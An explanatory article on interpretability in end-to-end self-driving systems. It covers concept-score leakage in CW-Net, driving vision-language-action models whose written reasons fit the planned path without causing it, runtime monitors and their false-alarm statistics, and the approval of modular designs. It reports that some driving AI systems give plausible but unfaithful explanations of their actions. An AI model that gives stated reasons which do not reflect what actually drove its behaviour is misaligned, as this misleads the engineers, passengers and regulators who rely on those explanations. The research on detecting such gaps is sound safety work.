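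### Three surprises on the road

Kenny and colleagues then ran CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver, on a closed course or a private lot. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the project, Tomov (2026) also mentions public roads around Las Vegas and describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. A screen showed the concept scores as percentages while the car drove.

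In one test, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off area. The driver assumed the area was the reason, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high. When he moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off.

This test used a different design, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original reward layer and had no influence on the path. The classifier was a readable branch like PARA-Drive's map, so the guarantee that comes with a bottleneck does not apply. The evidence that parked vehicles were the cause comes from moving the car, which presumably also changed its position relative to the pick-up area.

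In another test, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before it braked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same speeds and concept scores, which rules out the cone as the cause. This does not show that the car stopped because it represented a stopped vehicle ahead, since whatever it was reacting to may have raised the score and lowered the speed independently. A more direct test would hold this one score at an ordinary value and check whether R′ still output a stop.

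The cyclist test is the clearest case of the planner not using information the car had. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based backup overruled it. Anyone watching the perception display would have seen the car detect the cyclist and stop, and would have wrongly concluded that the planner had responded to the cyclist.

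The concept score suggested the correct conclusion here, but it was weak evidence on its own. The classifier missed more than half of the labelled cyclist scenes in the held-out data, so low scores would also be common for a planner that does respond to cyclists. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included too few cyclists, or that the training loss was unsuitable. Only the later analysis showed what had happened.

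### What 120 people believed

The three situations were replayed for 120 participants in an online study. One group read CW-Net's explanation of each situation, and a control group read that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it, a large difference (1.58 standard deviations).

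This shows that specific explanations can lead people to drop a wrong belief. It doesn't show that only correct explanations do so, because the control group had no rival explanation to consider. A fourth situation, which Kenny and colleagues left out of the results, suggests that incorrect explanations can also change what people believe. The car had braked for no visible reason while the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, and participants who read that explanation again differed significantly from the control group. The researchers then discovered that the braking was caused by a failure in the path generator, not by the concept. They note that the explanation eventually led them to the fault.

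The case also shows a gap in the guarantee. R′ can only select from the paths it receives, so if every candidate path involves braking, the car brakes regardless of the concept scores.

MIT News reports that the published version included larger online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. In these studies, the explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Predicting behaviour is a better test than rating a mistaken belief, because a persuasive but wrong explanation should make predictions worse.

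### Scores that carry more than their names

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward depends only on the concept scores. The scores are faithful in this sense, but the concept names may not describe what the scores measure.

Suppose "close to cyclist" has a score of 2% on a clear road and 4% whenever a van is parked ahead. A viewer would read both scores as "no cyclist". But a reward layer can learn to multiply the small difference by a large weight, so that the car steers around the van. Researchers call this leakage, because the cyclist score causes the manoeuvre by carrying information about the van.

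In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated with handwritten digits that a concept score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of images that contained no fours or fives. A second network then used the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time. The true labels could not have helped, because they were "no" for every image. But the score for "is a four" depends on how much an image looks like a four, which differs between a nine and a zero, for example.

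In that experiment, the concept network had never been trained on odd and even numbers. Training both parts together makes leakage worse, particularly when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had scores for only two of them. A predictor given only the true yes-or-no values of those two can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the missing fact decides half the cases. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. It had encoded the third fact in the scores for the other two, each of which predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.75.

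One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding uninformative concept scores brought accuracy down to near chance, as it should. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage is impossible by definition if the scores are rounded and the concepts are trained separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the images. They also tried adding spare unnamed scores and removing correlations between the scores, but neither stopped the leakage.

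Driving performance cannot reveal leakage, because leakage tends to improve performance or leave it unchanged. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore compares two simple classifiers for the task, one using the predicted concept scores and the other using the true concept labels. If the classifier using predicted scores does better, those scores must contain information that the labels do not. A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage of 0.052 and an energy-based design had only 0.002, but the energy-based design avoids leakage by predicting its answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which means it no longer has a bottleneck.

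### Does CW-Net leak?

C's scores probably carry more information than the meaning of the concepts. The preprint reports a "ranker accuracy" of 94% and 95% for two sets of concepts, presumably the share of cases in which CW-Net picked the same path as the original planner. R′ would be unlikely to match the original so closely if it used only the meaning of concepts that the classifier usually flags wrongly. C and R′ were also trained together, which encourages C to pack extra information into its scores.

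A stronger reason comes from the design of CW-Net, which computes a separate set of concept scores for each candidate path. A label such as "intersection" or "stop sign" describes the scene, so it applies equally to every path. If the classifier scored only the scene, all candidates would get the same scores and the same reward from R′, and the car could not choose between them. The choice therefore has to come from differences between candidates in the same scene. Some concepts, such as driving slowly or fast, can properly differ between candidates, but the set of ten concepts with the 95% ranker accuracy includes none for steering. Unless the candidates hardly differed in steering, R′ must have distinguished a left turn from a straight path using scores whose names have nothing to do with steering.

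The screen would not show most of this. The preprint's description suggests that R′ receives the raw scores used to compute the percentages. Raw scores of −6 and −8 correspond to probabilities of 0.25% and 0.03%, but a viewer would see 0% for both.

Low precision alone would not prove leakage. Precision depends on the threshold for flagging a concept, and rare concepts tend to have low precision even when a classifier ranks scenes sensibly. Speed classification was also fairly accurate, and speed may be enough to make the right choice in most ordinary driving. The published version's larger training set may have improved the other classifications.

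Rounding the concept scores and rerunning the same nuPlan scenarios would help show what the car acts on. If it drove as well as before, it would be relying on the named concepts. If it could no longer choose sensibly between paths, an engineer should read "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" as the label of a number that affects the path, not as the reason for stopping.

### Reasons that agree with the path

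Some driving networks now generate a written reason before they plan. They are called vision-language-action models because they combine camera images, text and driving in one network. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one from Nvidia that generates one sentence linking a driving decision to its causes, such as stopping to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. Alpamayo generates this sentence before it plans, so the planner can use it, unlike Hint-AD's sentences, which came from an attachment to a finished driving network.

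It is fairly simple to measure whether the sentence and the path agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a study of Alpamayo-R1 that extracts keywords from the stated reason and compares them with the recorded scene and the motion in the planned path. For the sentence about the pedestrian, this would mean looking for a pedestrian in the scene and checking whether the car's planned speed falls to zero. Developers can also train a model for agreement. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that Alpamayo-R1 is rewarded during reinforcement learning when its reasoning and action are consistent.

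The sentence can agree with the car's action without affecting it. Suppose a van ahead brakes while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The planner slows the car because of the van's brake lights, but the language part writes that the car is slowing for the pedestrian. The output passes every check because the pedestrian exists and the car does slow down, but the stated reason is false. Rewarding agreement doesn't rule this out, since the network can learn to write sentences that fit whatever path it was going to take.

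Alpamayo's design allows the planner to bypass the sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the planner, the part that generates the path, attends to the stored features of the images, the car's past motion and the prompt, as well as those of the sentence. It can therefore get everything it needs from the images.

The training sentences may themselves be guesses. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), a program first infers the car's action, such as slowing to a stop, from its recorded path. Several vision-language models are then given the scene and the action, and the reason they agree on most becomes the training label. The models aren't told what the human driver was reacting to. A network trained on such labels learns to produce reasons that fit a path, which is also what the agreement measures reward.

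### Changing the reason and watching the path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reason a driving model writes affects the path it plans. They had each of four models write a reason, altered it, and had the model plan a path from the altered version and the same camera images. For instance, they changed "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" to a statement that the road was clear and the car should keep its speed. In other versions, they swapped left and right, used a decision from another scene, replaced the text with dots or deleted it.

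A path can shift slightly after any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is

Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the distance between the new path and the one planned from the original text. They compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. If a reversed reason moved the path by 0.5 metres, a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 and blank cameras moved it by 4, then Δ would be 0.2 metres, or 5% of the effect of losing the cameras.

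In all four models, changing the meaning of the stated reason had a much smaller effect than blanking the cameras. An effect can be small by that standard and still matter, because a car without cameras has lost nearly everything it needs. The edited reasons also contradicted the images, and a safe planner should follow the images when they show a pedestrian but the text describes a clear road. The weak effect is therefore not a sign of bad driving, but it does mean that the stated reason poorly explains why the car drove as it did.

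Two of the models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, have the same architecture. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The text had only a weak effect on the path in both models, so reinforcement learning evidently did not make the path depend strongly on the text.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on their supposed causes. In 425 cases across three of the models, they erased the object named in the model's explanation from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. If the explanations were sound, the object would disappear from the explanation and the path would change. They conclude that the reasons are only weakly coupled to the driving. In a single scene, though, an unchanged path does not show that the explanation was wrong, since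 the car may have a second reason to stop, such as a red light behind an erased pedestrian.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, which parts of a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if those parts changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths. When a question described a changed scene, such as a green light turning red, most models either overreacted or planned nearly the same path as before.

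With so few models, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation, and it cannot show whether any one model uses its own reasoning. But the result does mean that good answers about a scene don't show how well the same network will drive in it.

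## What is a partial decoding good for in testing, monitoring and safety approval?

A decoded view can help engineers find faults even if it leaves out much of z and the planner doesn't use it. Suppose a test car runs a red light. If the decoded view showed a red light, engineers would check the planner first. If it showed green, the fault may lie earlier, in the camera or the encoder.

### Right and wrong views, right and wrong driving

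*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) distinguishes four cases, according to whether the car's action was correct and whether the explanation of it was. The same scheme works for a decoded map or object list if "correct" means that it matches the real scene.

| Decoded view | Driving | Where to look first | A useful next test |
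|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Planner | Change the decoded fact in z and see whether the path changes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Sensors and encoder | Train a stronger probe for the missing fact |
| Wrong | Right | Decoder | Train the same probe, then put the missed object in the car's way |
| Right | Right | No fault to look for yet | Erase an object from the images and see whether the path changes |

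The search for a fault narrows most when the decoded view is right but the car drives wrongly, because the fact on the display had probably reached z. The case of the cyclist in CW-Net's road tests was similar, because perception had detected him but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. This reasoning covers only facts that the view can show. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two roads that have similar free space when seen from above. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the other passes a school that has just let out, where children may run out between parked vehicles. A map of free space can be perfect in both scenes, yet a car that passes the school at the full speed limit may be driving badly. An engineer can't tell from the map whether z encoded the school.

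When both the view and the driving are wrong, z may lack the fact, or the decoder and the planner may have failed separately. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider this the worst case. In their example, a car drives through a red light and the explanation is that the light turned green. That explanation came from Video-LLaVA, a general video question-answering model with no access to the car's features, so its mistake is not evidence about what the car's network encoded. If a decoder that reads z made the same mistake, it would provide some evidence about that encoding.

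An error in the decoded view is often harmless when the driving is still correct. UniAD, for example, planned a reasonable path even though its tracker had missed objects. This would reassure an engineer only if the planner had picked up the objects from z without the tracker's help, but the objects may just have been out of the way.

A question can also lead a model to give a wrong explanation. When Atakishiyev and colleagues asked Video-LLaVA why a car was turning left, it answered that the car was avoiding a collision. There was no collision to avoid, and the car was turning right. The experiment used six hand-picked clips, some with deliberately misleading questions, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

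The engineer learns the least when everything looks right. AD-MLP showed that a planner can do well in open-loop tests without seeing the scene, and *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) criticizes these tests for the same reason. A correct map shown beside such a planner would make the planner look more competent than it is.

### Scenes the decoder has never seen

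The decoder learns only from labelled frames, while the planner also learns from unlabelled recordings, so they can make mistakes in different situations. For example, if no annotator ever labelled an overturned lorry, the object decoder may find no vehicle when one is lying across the lane. The planner may still steer around it, because it learned from thousands of drivers who steered around large obstacles.

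The decoder can be right while the planner fails when familiar objects call for unfamiliar behaviour. For example, if a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the decoder can correctly show a pedestrian and a red light while the planner, which has never had to follow hand signals, stops and blocks the junction.

An occupancy map can mark the cells under the lorry as filled without naming what fills them. Ullrich and colleagues report that occupancy-based methods cope better with new situations than object-based ones, but are less interpretable because people reason in terms of objects. The decoded view that is easiest to read may therefore be the first to fail on something unfamiliar.

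No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often decoders and planners fail separately on unfamiliar scenes. The nearest evidence compares whole networks. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trained versions of TransFuser using the features of different pre-trained vision networks as targets. Broadly, the targets that gave better road maps also gave better planning. The map scores came from versions trained with auxiliary heads and the planning scores from versions trained without them, so the link probably comes from the features rather than the heads.

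This helps an engineer choose between features, but a ranking of averages is of little use for judging single scenes. Suppose the map is wrong in 5 of 100 scenes and the path is wrong in 5. The averages are the same whether both are wrong in the same five scenes, so that the map would expose every planning failure, or never in the same scene, so that it would expose none. To find out which is closer to the truth, engineers would have to label scenes, for example from a city absent from the training data, and count the four combinations of right or wrong map and right or wrong path.

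### Twelve real failures in 112 alarms

A monitor can compare the planned path with the decoded view while the car drives and raise an alarm if they conflict, such as when the path runs through a decoded pedestrian. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner fails in 20 of 10,000 junction crossings. The monitor catches 12 of these failures and raises false alarms in 1% of the other 9,980 crossings, or about 100.

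| | Planning failure | Sound crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 100 | 112 |
| No alarm | 8 | 9,880 | 9,888 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 11% of the alarms are real, even though the false alarm rate seems low, because crossings without a failure outnumber failures by about 500 to 1. The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a failure from 0.2% to 11%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200.

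Whether this is good enough depends on what the alarm does. If it saves a recording for an engineer, she has 112 clips to watch instead of 10,000, and 12 of them show a real failure. If it triggers hard braking, the car will brake needlessly 100 times, and a vehicle behind may hit it. The engineers could make the alarm less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but missed three more real failures, there would be about 19 alarms, 9 of them real, and 11 failures would go undetected.

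A second monitor could catch some of the eight missed failures, as long as it fails for different reasons than the first. If it also catches 60% of failures, independently of the first, about three would remain undetected. But if z contained no information about the pedestrian in all eight cases, no monitor that depends on the same z could detect those failures, however good its decoder.

Someone also has to find the failures that the alarms missed. A team that reviews only the alarms will find 12 failures and none of the 8 missed ones. In a simulator, collisions reveal those 8. On the road, people would have to review a random sample of crossings without alarms. Only 8 of those 9,888 crossings are failures, so they would have to watch more than a thousand on average to find one. Even with all 20 failures known, the 60% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

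### Checks on the path and explanations for people

A safety check can use decoded objects even if the planner did not. If the decoder places a pedestrian in the lane 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h, and the planned path puts the car there in two seconds, a simple program can detect the conflict and reject the path. The decoder only has to be right about where the pedestrian is. The check is most valuable when the planner has ignored the pedestrian. An explanation given to a passenger, however, has to be faithful to what the planner used, because it is supposed to give the car's actual reason for what it did.

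Waymo describes a check of the first kind in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It says that the parts of its driving model exchange learned features, and that the training signal passes through the whole model. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo uses to validate correctness and safety while the car is driving. A separate onboard layer then verifies the planned paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

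Waymo calls the layer independent, but the two posts do not make clear how independent it is. In the 2025 description, the part of the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the path and those signals could both be wrong. The posts do not specify whether the layer has its own access to the sensors, or how often it rejects a path. The layer is also based on AI, so its developers have to show that it, too, works on unfamiliar scenes.

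Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving networks, puts more of the job inside the network. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. He does not mention a separate program that checks the path against this map. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its programmers did not foresee. He has a point about rules that prescribe manoeuvres, since nobody can write one for every situation. A rule against driving into an occupied cell is much more general, though it still fails if the decoder does not mark the cell as occupied.

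The safety map has not fully reassured Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions.

Wayve has also offered explanations to people through Lingo-1, which answers users' questions about why the car drives as it does (Fortune, 2023). Such an answer has an effect only if somebody acts on it. Atakishiyev and colleagues give an example in which a driver could act. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated. A message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would let a driver notice the mistake and brake.

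This works only if the explanation describes the car's error correctly and the driver reacts quickly. In an experiment that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite, people who had four seconds to take over reacted faster than people who had seven, but took over less well. In a robotaxi, the passenger may have only a stop button. Live explanations are therefore a weak safeguard in emergencies, though they can help a safety driver learn over weeks how a test car tends to behave.

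Explanations may be more useful after a crash. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty driverless car hits a girl with no witnesses. They propose that investigators use a log of the car's actions and explanations to find out whether it detected her before the impact, whether it registered the impact and stopped, and whether it called for help.

However, a log of sentences or maps limits investigators to what the decoder was built to output. If the log has no entry for the girl, they cannot tell whether z contained no information about her or the decoder failed to extract it. Saving z as well would let them fit new probes later. With 2.56 million numbers per moment, two bytes per number and ten moments per second, the last 30 seconds before a crash take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Alternatively, investigators could recompute z from saved sensor recordings and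 the exact version of the network.

### Approval when the parts exchange unnamed numbers

A car must be approved before it carries passengers, and the usual approval method relies on modules. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces let engineers verify each module separately and replace one without reverifying the whole system. For example, a specification might require the perception module to list every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within half a metre. A team can test that without running the planner.

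Nobody can write such a specification for a vector of 256 unnamed numbers. Ullrich and colleagues sort the interfaces in recent driving systems by how explicit they are, from explicit maps and lists of objects to implicit latent features. They classify the queries in UniAD and VAD as hybrid, because a defined query extracts information that has no defined form.

Engineers could test the decoded boxes and maps instead, but whether this works depends on where the decoder sits. In some systems, as Ullrich and colleagues describe them, the features stay machine-readable throughout and human-readable versions branch off to the side, so a test of the decoded output covers only that branch. In others, the parts exchange something that both machines and people can read, and testing it covers what the planner receives.

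Suppose engineers upgrade to a new encoder whose features are a rotated version of the old ones, and fit a new decoder to it. The decoded map is as good as before, so the decoder passes its test. But the planner was trained on the unrotated features, so its paths are now nonsense. The engineers have to retrain or adapt the planner and then test the driving again.

Readable interfaces also leave some problems unsolved. Ullrich and colleagues warn that approving modules separately reaches its limits when the modules depend on one another in a circle. Suppose the car plans to merge in front of another vehicle. The prediction module uses this plan to forecast that the other driver will brake, and the planner then uses the forecast to calculate that there is enough room to merge. Both outputs are plausible and within their specifications, but each relies on the other. The actual driver may not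 brake, even though a display would show a merge into a sufficient gap.

They still aim for approval by module. They suggest defining interfaces by data, supplementing tests of the parts with methods that address the whole system, and attaching quality measures to the interfaces or to the readable branches. For now this is a research programme, and they present their own architecture as hypothetical.

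Developers disagree about how much of this a safe car needs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has the most driverless experience to support this view, but Axios notes that stricter standards would also favour the company with the longest head start. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, told Shirouzu that he would not call either approach safer.

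Atakishiyev and colleagues expect transparency to help authorities judge whether a car's decisions follow the rules. A partial decoding works best for this when the claims are narrow. For example, a developer could claim that the car never takes a path through a pedestrian that the decoder shows, which a check can enforce and a test can refute. The developer has to make a separate claim about how often the decoder misses pedestrians, and support it with labelled scenes, including unfamiliar ones. Neither claim covers the children still hidden behind the parked cars outside the school, so a regulator would also need to see how the car drives there.
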